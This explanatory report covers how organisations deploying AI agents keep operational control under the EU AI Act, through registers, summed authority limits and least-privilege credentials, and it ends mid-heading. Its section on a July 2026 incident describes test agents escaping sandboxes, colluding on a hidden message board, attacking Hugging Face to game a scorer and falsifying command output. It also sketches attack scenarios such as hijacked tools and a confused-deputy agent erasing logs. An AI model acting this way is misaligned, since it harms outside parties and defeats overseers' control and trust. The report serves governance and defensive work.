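# How organisations keep operational control of AI systems after conformity assessment

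## What conformity assessment checks and what it leaves to the deploying organisation

A conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. European law has relied on these procedures for decades for products such as toys and medical devices. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, applies the same method to AI systems that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The assessment covers one system, mostly before it is used with real customers. The organisation that then runs the system has to keep it under control from day to day, often along with many systems from other suppliers.

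The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, or deploying organisation, uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. A bank that licenses a credit-scoring tool from a software company is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

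Most of the Act's obligations concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the European product-safety laws in the Act's Annex I. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed under one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category by documenting that it poses no significant risk.

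An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as software, accounts or payment systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for providers, distinguishes agents by their ability to break a goal into sub-tasks, call on outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each, change things outside themselves (such as by sending an email or making a payment) and adjust their plans to the results. The Act does not define agents, but it covers AI systems of any design, and agents fit its definition of an AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for bodies that assess systems, but the list does not define the term either.

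Operational control means the deployer's practical ability to know what its AI systems are doing, keep them within set limits, and stop or correct them in time. It is not a term of the Act. A deployer can have very little operational control over a system that has passed its assessment, for instance if nobody in the organisation knows which accounts the system can use.

### The assessment step by step

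The provider must first meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, manage the quality of training and test data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and supply instructions for use. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

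These requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to conform. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) note that a company may in theory find its own technical solution, but that cost and paperwork usually push it towards the standard. However, according to Nannini and colleagues, six of the seven main standards were still working drafts in early 2026 and had not reached public consultation; the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year.

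Article 43 governs the choice of assessment procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess themselves, without an outside body. Under this "internal control" procedure, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and post-market monitoring plan match that documentation.

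For biometric systems, the remaining area, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessment organisation designated by a member state. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance.

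For products under Annex I, the provider generally follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added. This often, but not always, involves an outside assessor. The European Union clarified in its July amendment that a manufacturer need not choose third-party assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component.

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance, and affixes the CE marking. For most Annex III systems, the provider also registers itself and the system in an EU database before the system goes on the market. Providers that have used the exemption for systems without significant risk must register too, although the July amendment reduced the information they have to submit. If someone later makes a substantial modification to the system, it must be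 assessed again.

When a deployer receives a conforming credit-scoring tool, the evidence of conformity is usually the provider's assessment of its own product. Berendt and colleagues think this contradicts independent oversight and want mandatory, periodic third-party audits. Such audits would make the certificate more trustworthy, but an outside auditor would still be reading the same technical documentation. That documentation describes how the system can interact with other software. It cannot list the accounts a particular bank will hand over, the number of cases the bank will send through the system, or the other systems the bank already uses.

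### Duties that continue in use

The Act's obligations continue after the declaration. Article 14 is formally a design requirement, but it concerns the period of use. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, with measures proportionate to its risks, autonomy and context. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

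That last requirement comes closest to operational control as defined above, but it has practical limits even when people oversee the system well. Article 14 does not specify how quickly the system must halt, and a stop button acts on only one system.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance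 authority, the national body that enforces the rules on products already on sale. Article 27 also requires public bodies and deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime. Much of that data has to come from deployers. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. It is still unclear what this will mean day to day. The European Union dropped the binding template for monitoring plans that the original Act called for, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

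Under Article 73 the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider generally has fifteen days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a critical-infrastructure disruption. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, before anyone else.

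### When these duties apply

As of October 2026, almost none of this binds anyone yet. Under the original Act, most high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions, and the duty of providers and deployers to support AI literacy |
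| 2 August 2026 | General application date of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification, requirements and duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for systems under the product laws in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements (including Article 14) and the duties of providers and deployers (including Article 26). Articles 72 and 73 are outside those sections and formally kept the August 2026 date. But they concern high-risk systems, so until the classification rules apply, they in effect cover no systems. The National Law Review warned organisations against treating the delay as a broad pause in AI regulation, which is fair, since the prohibitions and the Act's general application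 date are unchanged.

A transitional rule may matter more to deployers than the delay. Except for systems intended for public authorities, high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's explanation, it is enough for one unit of the same type and model to have been lawfully on the market before those dates. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model in 2029 could therefore receive one that never went through the assessment, provided its design has not changed significantly since before December 2027.

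### Whether the Act leaves a gap

Suppose a bank has four AI systems, all approved by its risk committee. One raises credit limits and another blocks suspicious card payments. The other two are agents, one that answers customers and can refund fees, and one that contacts customers who are behind on payments. Monthly reports show that each system's error rate is within its tolerance.

The report does not cover the system's authority, reach or speed. Authority is what a system may decide or do without further approval. The credit system, for example, may raise a customer's limit by up to €1,000. Reach is the people, data, accounts and connected systems that a system can affect. The credit system can affect every card account the bank has. Speed is the number of actions a system can take in a given time. At 500 decisions a minute, the credit system could commit the bank to €30 million of new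 lending in an hour, even with an error rate that no one would question.

The figures are invented, but *Compliance Is Not Control* (Hossain, 2026) recounts a similar situation from a senior banking executive. In a boardroom discussion of credit risk, the models were performing within tolerance, until a director asked, "How much authority have we actually given this system?" Nobody could answer, because nobody had ever quantified it in money, customers or speed. The anecdote is second-hand, the bank is unnamed, and Hossain promotes a governance product, MANDATE Suite, for the problem it illustrates, so it is an example and not evidence of how common the problem is.

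Hossain concludes from it that the Act governs what must happen before deployment and what an organisation must disclose after things go wrong, but not whether an enterprise remains in control once dozens or hundreds of systems operate together. The first half of that claim is too strong, because Articles 14, 26 and 72 all concern the time in between. Article 26 even requires a deployer to stop using a system that it has reason to think is dangerous.

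The case for the existing law is stronger than Hossain allows. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, because legislators chose a definition broad enough to cover new designs. Oversight measures must increase with a system's autonomy. On their reading, a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. They also hold that a provider's basic task is to make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, which together nearly describe its reach.

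Data protection, cybersecurity and sectoral rules apply alongside the Act. Article 26 lets financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules of financial services law. This suggests that the legislators expected control of the whole organisation to come from those rules rather than from a product-safety law.

A conformity assessment covers one system and its intended purpose. The deployer's duties to follow instructions, keep logs and report incidents also apply to that one system. Article 9 limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the provider has little control over how many other systems the deployer runs or what permissions they have. Article 72 does cover interaction with other AI systems, but it places that duty on the provider, who usually cannot see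 the deployer's other systems.

In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) describe working with an external auditor to assess a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation. They mapped the whole decision process, including both the provider's tool and the deployer's recruitment procedure, as a chain of steps in which a person or a program turns some information into other information. They argue that because the law separates provider from deployer, neither side's file shows how the system, its users and the people affected influence one another, and that assessors then mistake properties of a component for properties of the whole process. This is a single case, reported by the method's developers to reflect on their method, so it cannot show how often system-level checks miss something important. It does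 show that an assessor can examine the deployer's side as well, though this takes much more work than a checklist.

The Act also covers only some of the AI systems a deployer might use. In Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, as is a finance agent that judges creditworthiness. An ordinary customer-service agent is not high-risk, even if it can issue refunds, and neither is an agent that checks invoices and triggers payment. At the imaginary bank, the credit system would probably need a conformity assessment, but the fraud system would not, because Annex III expressly excludes financial fraud detection from its entry on creditworthiness. The customer-service agent would become high-risk only if the bank connected it to credit decisions. For systems that are not high-risk, the main general duties are to be transparent with the people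 who deal with them and to support staff AI literacy. Since July, the European Union has stated that the literacy duty does not guarantee that anyone will reach a particular level of knowledge.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 may narrow this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that, under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly and consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer does not help if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

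The exclusion creates a risk for deployers, though. If a bank uses a general-purpose agent to judge loan applications, it changes the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so it must carry out the whole assessment. The July amendment obliges the original provider to help in such cases by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. That obligation does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank would then have to prove the conformity of a system whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

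Finally, Hossain is right that no duty in the Act caps what an organisation's systems may do in combination, or how fast. A provider might well build a rate limit into one product to meet Article 9 or Article 15, and a careful deployer might set one under Article 26, but neither has to add up the limits across systems. In the bank's case, all four systems could comply fully even if nobody knew how much they could spend, lend, block or refund in total in an afternoon.

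### What the Act asks of those who deploy agents

Gardhouse and colleagues provide the most detailed legal analysis of this question. They deliberately examine the agents that the Act covers most fully, those that qualify as high-risk and run on a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Any weakness they find is likely to be worse for an invoice agent, because far fewer rules apply to it.

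The analysis starts with Article 15, which uses accuracy, consistency and robustness as proxies for good performance. Accuracy requires a right answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and often no single decision is correct. Consistency is usually measured as the variation in accuracy scores, so it has the same problem. Robustness suits agents better because it concerns stable behaviour as conditions change, but the Act mostly ties it to technical faults and to remedies such as backups and fail-safes. An agent may pursue its goal by means nobody intended without having a technical fault.

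For deployers, they find that the only duties relevant to ensuring performance are the monitoring and logging in Article 26. They call this "comparatively light" and find it concerning, because the deployer decides which tools an agent gets, what permissions it holds and in what environment it works. They leave out the duty to assign competent overseers because they discuss oversight separately, where they judge the Act's approach poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Including that duty would not change the conclusion much, because it requires a person to oversee the agent but does not settle what the agent may do.

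One of their examples shows why the deployer's choices matter so much. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, which lost money in the first trial. A later version, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did considerably better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The size of the failure is a poor guide to ordinary business use, because a vending machine is very different from a loan book and staff who enjoy talking a machine into bargains are not typical customers. But performance probably depends on the setting in ordinary business use too, and an assessment that the provider completes in advance has no good way of capturing that.

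This analysis rests only on legal texts. The high-risk duties are still more than a year away, so no regulator has yet enforced Article 26 against the deployer of an agent, and a demanding regulator might read extensive requirements into words like "appropriate technical and organisational measures". But legislation can require limits on automated action explicitly, as the European Union's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments does. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to place their systems under appropriate trading thresholds and limits. The AI Act has no equivalent for the refund agent or the credit model, so a deployer that wants such limits has to set them itself.

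## Registering AI systems and adding up their authority

To limit what its AI systems can do together, a deployer first has to know which systems it has and what each may do. The usual tool is a register, an internal list of every AI system in use. The EU database of high-risk systems mainly holds providers' entries about their own products, so it cannot replace an internal register. A bank's refund agent would not normally appear in the database, and the entry for the bank's credit model would not show which of the bank's accounts the model can change.

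### What a register records

A useful entry tells a reader who answers for the system, what it may do and what else a fault could affect. For the refund agent at the imaginary bank, it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions and refund fees |
| Credentials | One service account, which no other system uses |
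| Limits | Refunds of up to €50 each, 400 a day |
| Connected systems | Customer records (read), card ledger (read and write), email (send) |
| Review date | 1 March 2027; the authority lapses unless the owner renews it |

Credentials are the keys, passwords or tokens with which a system proves its identity to other software.

The limits in a register entry need the most care. A policy may cap refunds at €50 while the agent's account can post a refund of any size. Hossain (2026), in *Your AI Governance Certification Doesn’t Mean Your AI Is Safe*, holds that a system's authority is whatever the infrastructure permits, regardless of the policy. That seems right, because a written rule will not stop a faulty agent. An accurate entry would give both limits and flag the difference.

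The review date matters because people rarely withdraw permissions that cause no trouble. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for teams that use AI agents in cybersecurity, has a row for each workflow that lists the level of autonomy, the person accountable for it and the date the permission expires. Listing workflows rather than products lets an organisation give the same agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. A bank, for example, might let an agent refund fees freely but make it ask before closing an account.

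Registers can easily leave out how control returns to people. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) lists this among the decisions an organisation has to make whenever it delegates work to an agent, along with what to delegate, how much authority to grant and who oversees it. The paper argues that current practice obscures these decisions. The bank's entry should therefore also name who takes over the open refund cases when someone switches the agent off.

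It is not always obvious what counts as one system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom note in joint guidance that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. The refund agent above can pay out €20,000 a day. If it could create ten sub-agents, each with the same limit, they could pay out another €200,000 a day, and the register would still show one agent with a limit of €20,000. The entry has to state whether an agent may create others and whether they all share a single limit.

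### Checking the register against what is running

A register starts to go out of date as soon as someone completes it. Teams connect new tools, suppliers add features to software the organisation already uses, and people who understood the entries move to other jobs.

To reconcile the register, someone has to compile a second list without relying on the first. The identity system shows which accounts software is using, cloud bills and supplier invoices show what the organisation is paying for, and network logs show which outside AI services its computers contact. Some systems will be running without an entry. Others will have an entry but no longer run, and someone should close their accounts because, as *Compliance Is Not Control* warns, a system that no longer exists on paper can still exist in practice while its identity remains active. A system that appears on both lists with different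 details is easier to overlook, such as a refund agent whose account has since gained permission to change customers' addresses.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and tying that identity to an authorised role in the register. They also recommend that the organisation periodically compare the register with its live agents and deny access to any agent or key not on it. The agencies address this advice mainly to developers, but a deployer decides who can log in to its own systems, so it can apply the same rule there.

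Denying access to unlisted agents works better than counting them, because the owner sees at once that the agent doesn't work and has to come forward. But the organisation can deny access only to systems it controls. An employee can still paste customer data into an outside chatbot from a personal account. A supplier can also add an agent to software that already has access, and that agent will use credentials the register lists as legitimate.

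It is hard to establish how often organisations find AI systems they did not know about. Hossain reports that a quarterly reconciliation at a large Australian enterprise found three unregistered AI systems in production. The teams responsible had sincerely believed that existing approvals covered the systems. That misunderstanding is a plausible cause, but Hossain does not say how many systems the enterprise had registered or how it searched, so there is no way to calculate a rate. Questionnaires are also limited, because managers can report only the unknown systems their organisation has already found.

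The agencies illustrate their advice with hypothetical scenarios and Hossain with stories from consulting work, so neither measures how much harm a register prevents. The case for a register rests mostly on the logic that nobody can cap, monitor or switch off a system they do not know about.

### Adding up daily limits

Aggregate authority is what all of an organisation's AI systems could decide or do together, including by combining permitted actions. The easiest part to work out is the sum of the systems' limits, which someone can add up once the limits are in one place.

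A retailer with daily sales of €3 million might have three AI systems, one to set discounts, one to order stock, and one to give customers credit.

| System | Limit | Most it can commit in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing system | Discounts of up to 10% on €3 million of sales | €300,000 |
| Purchasing agent | 40 orders of up to €5,000 | €200,000 |
| Credit system | 100 credit lines of up to €2,000 | €200,000 |
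| Total | | €700,000 |

The sales, procurement and credit departments each approved one of these systems. Suppose the finance director must approve any arrangement that can commit more than €500,000 a day. None of the three requests would have reached the director, although together the systems can commit €700,000 a day.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which might exclude some of these systems. But people usually judge risk task by task, which is how the retailer arrived at its total. A single €5,000 order is a small risk for a company of this size, but 40 a day from an unmonitored agent is a larger one.

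The total also grows with sales, because the pricing system's limit is a percentage, while the purchasing agent and the credit system have limits in euros. If the discounts attract enough customers to raise sales at list prices to €4 million, the same 10% comes to €400,000. The table covers only one day, and the possible loss depends on how many days a fault lasts.

On most days the three systems would commit far less than €700,000, but one fault could affect several of them at once, because systems in one company often use the same data or run on the same supplier's model. If someone scrambles the product codes in a stock file, for example, the pricing system may discount scarce goods while the purchasing agent reorders goods that already fill the warehouse. Such shared faults make it more likely that all three systems will wrongly reach their limits on the same day. If each did so on one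 day in a hundred, and the faults were independent, all three would do so together only once in a million days.

### The autonomy budget

Hossain proposes extending this kind of addition beyond money, in response to a question that a former regulator asked at a board meeting in another of Hossain's anecdotes. If the board approved one autonomous system today, what would stop the organisation from deploying ten by the end of the year, each compliant, that together held more authority than the board had ever sanctioned? According to Hossain, nothing would have stopped it.

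Under the proposed "autonomy budget", every AI system gets a score for Autonomous Decision Authority Exposure (ADAE). The score combines four weighted dimensions: financial authority, customer reach, operational reach and speed ("decision velocity"). Hossain then adds loadings, like surcharges on an insurance premium, for actions that are hard to reverse, arrangements in which several agents work together, and dependence on a small number of providers. If a supplier cannot show the deployer how its system behaves in production, the system goes into the highest band.

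The organisation adds up the scores and compares the total with a ceiling that its board has approved. With a ceiling of 1,000 points, for example, a total of 800 would trigger a mandatory board review. At 900, the organisation could deploy no new systems. At 1,000, executives who wanted more systems would need a resolution of the full board to raise the ceiling.

The budget is also the "central innovation" of the MANDATE Suite, the product that Hossain built and promotes. The article reports no test of the budget, no comparison between organisations that use it and those that do not, and no evidence that systems with high scores cause larger losses. For the full scoring model, Hossain refers readers to a 2026 preprint, published without prior peer review. The autonomy budget is a proposal with a plausible purpose, but the article gives deployers no evidence that it reduces losses.

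### Adding unlike things

Hossain claims that the board can then state its exposure "Not approximately. Precisely." This claim is the weakest part of the proposal, because even the retailer's €700,000, which is all in one currency, combines different kinds of exposure. The company never recovers the revenue it gives up in a discount, but it still receives goods from an unnecessary purchase, and most borrowers repay.

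A more careful estimate would allow for what the company gets back. Suppose it could resell unwanted goods for half their price, and 10% of new lending would go bad. If all three systems reached their limits in error, the loss would be:

€300,000 + €100,000 + €20,000 = €420,000

But 10% is the default rate for a credit system that works. A faulty one might lend to the applicants least likely to repay. If 60% of that lending were not repaid, the credit loss would be €120,000 and the total €520,000. The refined estimate therefore depends on a default rate that the fault may change. The cruder figure of €700,000 requires no assumption about defaults, as long as the company treats it as a ceiling on commitments and not as a forecast of losses.

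The ADAE score has a harder problem, because money, customers and speed have no common unit. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the weights can decide the result. Take a loan system that scores 8 out of 10 for financial authority and 2 on each of the other dimensions. Compare it with a debt-collection agent that scores 2 for financial authority, 7 for customer reach, 3 for operational reach and 6 for speed. These scores are invented, and a simple weighted average is enough to show the effect:

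| Weights | Loan system | Debt-collection agent |
|---|---|---|
| All four dimensions equal | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Financial authority 70%, the others 10% each | 6.2 | 3.0 |

The debt-collection agent uses more of the budget than the loan system in the first row and less in the second, although neither system has changed.

Hossain's list of dimensions varies. *Beyond the “Model” Trap*, an earlier post, gives financial impact, customer reach and reversibility as examples. The article on certification treats reversibility as a loading, and operational reach and speed as dimensions. Revising a method is normal, but a board should not call a figure precise if each revision would change it.

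In *Compliance Is Not Control*, Hossain argues that if an organisation can measure and cap financial exposure, it can do the same with machine authority. Regulators do require banks to add up different kinds of exposure, by multiplying each asset by a risk weight, and to hold capital in proportion to the total. Those weights draw on long records of defaults, and bankers and regulators still argue about them. Hossain cites no comparable record of losses from AI systems, so the analogy supports capping machine authority much better than it supports measuring it precisely.

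A deployer can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping separate totals. It could set separate ceilings for euros committed per day, customers affected, and records that its systems can change or delete. A low figure for money then could not offset a high one for customers. The board would have more numbers to read and would still have to decide where to set each ceiling. A single score could still be used to prompt a review, because for that purpose it only has to rise when authority grows. Someone outside the department that wants the new system should do the scoring, since the department benefits from a low score.

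### Authority that comes from combinations

Even accurate totals leave out what systems can do by combining their permissions. Suppose a company uses one agent to add suppliers to its approved list and another to pay invoices from approved suppliers, up to 40 a day at €5,000 each. The supplier agent cannot spend anything, so its financial authority is zero, while the payment agent's is €200,000 a day.

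The total is €200,000 with or without the supplier agent. But having the agent means the money can go to anyone who gets it to add them, rather than only to suppliers that a person has checked.

Accountants guard against this by separating duties. One person adds a supplier and another pays it, so a fraud needs both to agree. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend the same principle for agents, with distinct roles and strict controls where one agent hands work to another. The company in the example could claim to follow this principle because it has a separate agent for each task, but two agents may offer much less protection than two people. If they run on the same model and read the same forged email, the same trick may work on both.

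The agencies describe a similar weakness in one of their scenarios. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. In another scenario, several agents with limited scopes handle a payment together, and when an error occurs, it is hard to tell which agent caused it. Both scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

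Checking every combination of systems becomes impractical as their number grows. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An organisation can more easily start from an outcome it wants to prevent and work backwards. For money to reach a fraudulent supplier, somebody or something must add the supplier, accept an invoice, approve it and pay it. If AI systems can do all four between them, the organisation has an automatic route from a forged invoice to a payment, however small each permission is. It can break the route by giving one of the steps to a person.

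This method depends on the register's field for connected systems. The supplier agent and the payment agent may come from different vendors and never exchange a message. They are connected only because one writes to the supplier list and the other reads it. The company might not apply Hossain's loading for agents that work together, because its staff may not think of these two that way.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

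The supplier and payment agents stay within their permissions. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI combined in a way nobody had permitted and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The agents had separate tasks and were supposed to work independently, in isolated virtual computers, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model it did not intend to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the two events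 the next day.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Shivam (2026) reported in the Business Standard that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

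More than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for credentials and others coordinated the work. In the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, the most common motive for joining the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's version did not make the check they were trying to get around, and the attack did not improve their scores.

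The agents also influenced one another. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent identified that the next step would harm an outside company without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says the incident happened partly because agents adopted goals from one another. Testing an agent alone would not reveal how it responds to such pressure.

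Adding up the agents' approved authority would not have revealed the danger either. None of the 1,200 agents had permission to use the message board or enter Hugging Face's systems, so the total would have included no authority for those actions. Such totals are informative only if the agents stay within their approved limits.

An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed. Had someone entered the observation in a register those leaders consulted, they might have understood the problem sooner. But the register would have needed reliable information. Agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators had. According to Greenblatt, the cases they saw were tests that were easy to notice. A deployer reconciling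 its register should still take the list of live agents from records the agents cannot alter.

It is uncertain how far the incident applies to ordinary organisations. The agents were assigned to break into software, and they used unusually high reasoning effort. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. A purchasing agent that does routine work under its provider's normal safeguards is in a very different position. However, about 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the research model, and OpenAI expects many other companies' models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

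The investigation relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from a single week, and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR took no payment for the investigation.

The incident is good evidence that agents can act as a group even when their operator sets them up and assesses them individually. Deployers should record agents that can use the same mailbox, folder or database as connected in the register, even if nobody designed them to work together, and have them tested together as well as separately.

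## Limiting permissions and reach

A deployer can enforce the limits in its register only by building them into the accounts, software and networks that its AI systems use.

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent is about to order 200 kettles for €4,000. The agent's language model produces text that names a tool, "create order", and gives the details, but it cannot place the order by itself. Ordinary software around the model reads this text and runs the tool under the agent's account. The tool presents a credential to the purchasing system, which checks whether that account may place an order of this size. The tool then sends the order over the network to the supplier, and the purchasing system adds €4,000 to the company's open orders.

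The model generates the request, but every later step happens in software that the deployer can usually configure. Most deployers cannot change the model or reliably predict what it will request, so they have the most control over these later steps.

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies recommend restrictions at every step. One partner, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published its own interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

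### Identity and credentials

The NCSC advises organisations to give each agent a unique identity that distinguishes it from human users, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The quickest way to set up a purchasing agent is to give it the login of the employee who installs it, but then the purchasing system cannot distinguish the agent's orders from the employee's, and the agent can do everything the employee can. If the agent has its own account, the company can give it fewer rights than the employee and can close the account without locking anyone out.

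Each agent should have its own account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them between agents or protect them poorly. A thief can then act as the agent. Monitoring software may miss this because it looks for unusual behaviour and the activity comes from a trusted account.

A short-lived credential limits what a thief can do with it. The purchasing agent may order up to €200,000 of goods a day. If a thief steals a credential that is valid for 90 days and nobody notices, they could order €18 million of goods. If it expires after an hour, they would normally get no more than one day's allowance. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and separate credentials for high-impact actions, issued only when the agent needs them. Short lifetimes offer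 much less protection against an agent that misuses its own access, since it can obtain a new credential.

The NCSC goes further, suggesting that the agent need not hold the credential at all. A proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and another service, can add the credential to each request after it leaves the agent. An agent that never has the credential cannot paste it into an email or be tricked into revealing it. The agent can still send a bad order through the proxy, so the purchasing system must still check what the agent is allowed to do.

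The NCSC also counts authenticated sessions among an agent's credentials. Such sessions are easy to overlook when an agent works through a web browser. If an employee has logged in to the company's bank in that browser, the agent may be able to use the bank account without having the password.

### The permission check

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its present task requires. For the purchasing agent, the difference might look like this:

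| Resource | Access that is convenient to grant | Access the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list | Read and change | Read |
| Orders | Create, change, approve and delete | Create, up to €5,000 each |
| Payments | Approve | None |
| Contracts | Read and change | Read agreed prices |
| Email | The whole purchasing department's mailbox | Send from its own address to approved suppliers |

Giving an agent broad permissions saves time, because nobody has to work out in advance what it will need and it rarely stops to ask for more. But broad permissions can also let an agent that is only supposed to order kettles change a supplier's contract.

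Permissions can also cover too many people's data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking. They recommend granting extra rights for a particular sub-task and withdrawing them as soon as it ends.

For this to work, software has to check permissions at every request. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent uses a scheduling component from another supplier, and the organisation grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on saved approvals, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The agent is poorly isolated from other agents, so the attacker then reaches those that handle billing and refunds. The agencies propose a central service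 that decides on each request when the agent makes it.

Sometimes the agent has permission but the person instructing it does not. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent installs software updates and can change any file on the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent does both. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

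Narrower file access would have protected the logs, and so would checking the insider's rights as well as the agent's. The second option keeps the agent more useful, because an authorised administrator could still have it clear old logs, but every request must then carry the identity of the person who made it. That becomes difficult when one agent passes a task to another and the second receives only the first agent's identity.

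### The AWS disruption of December 2025

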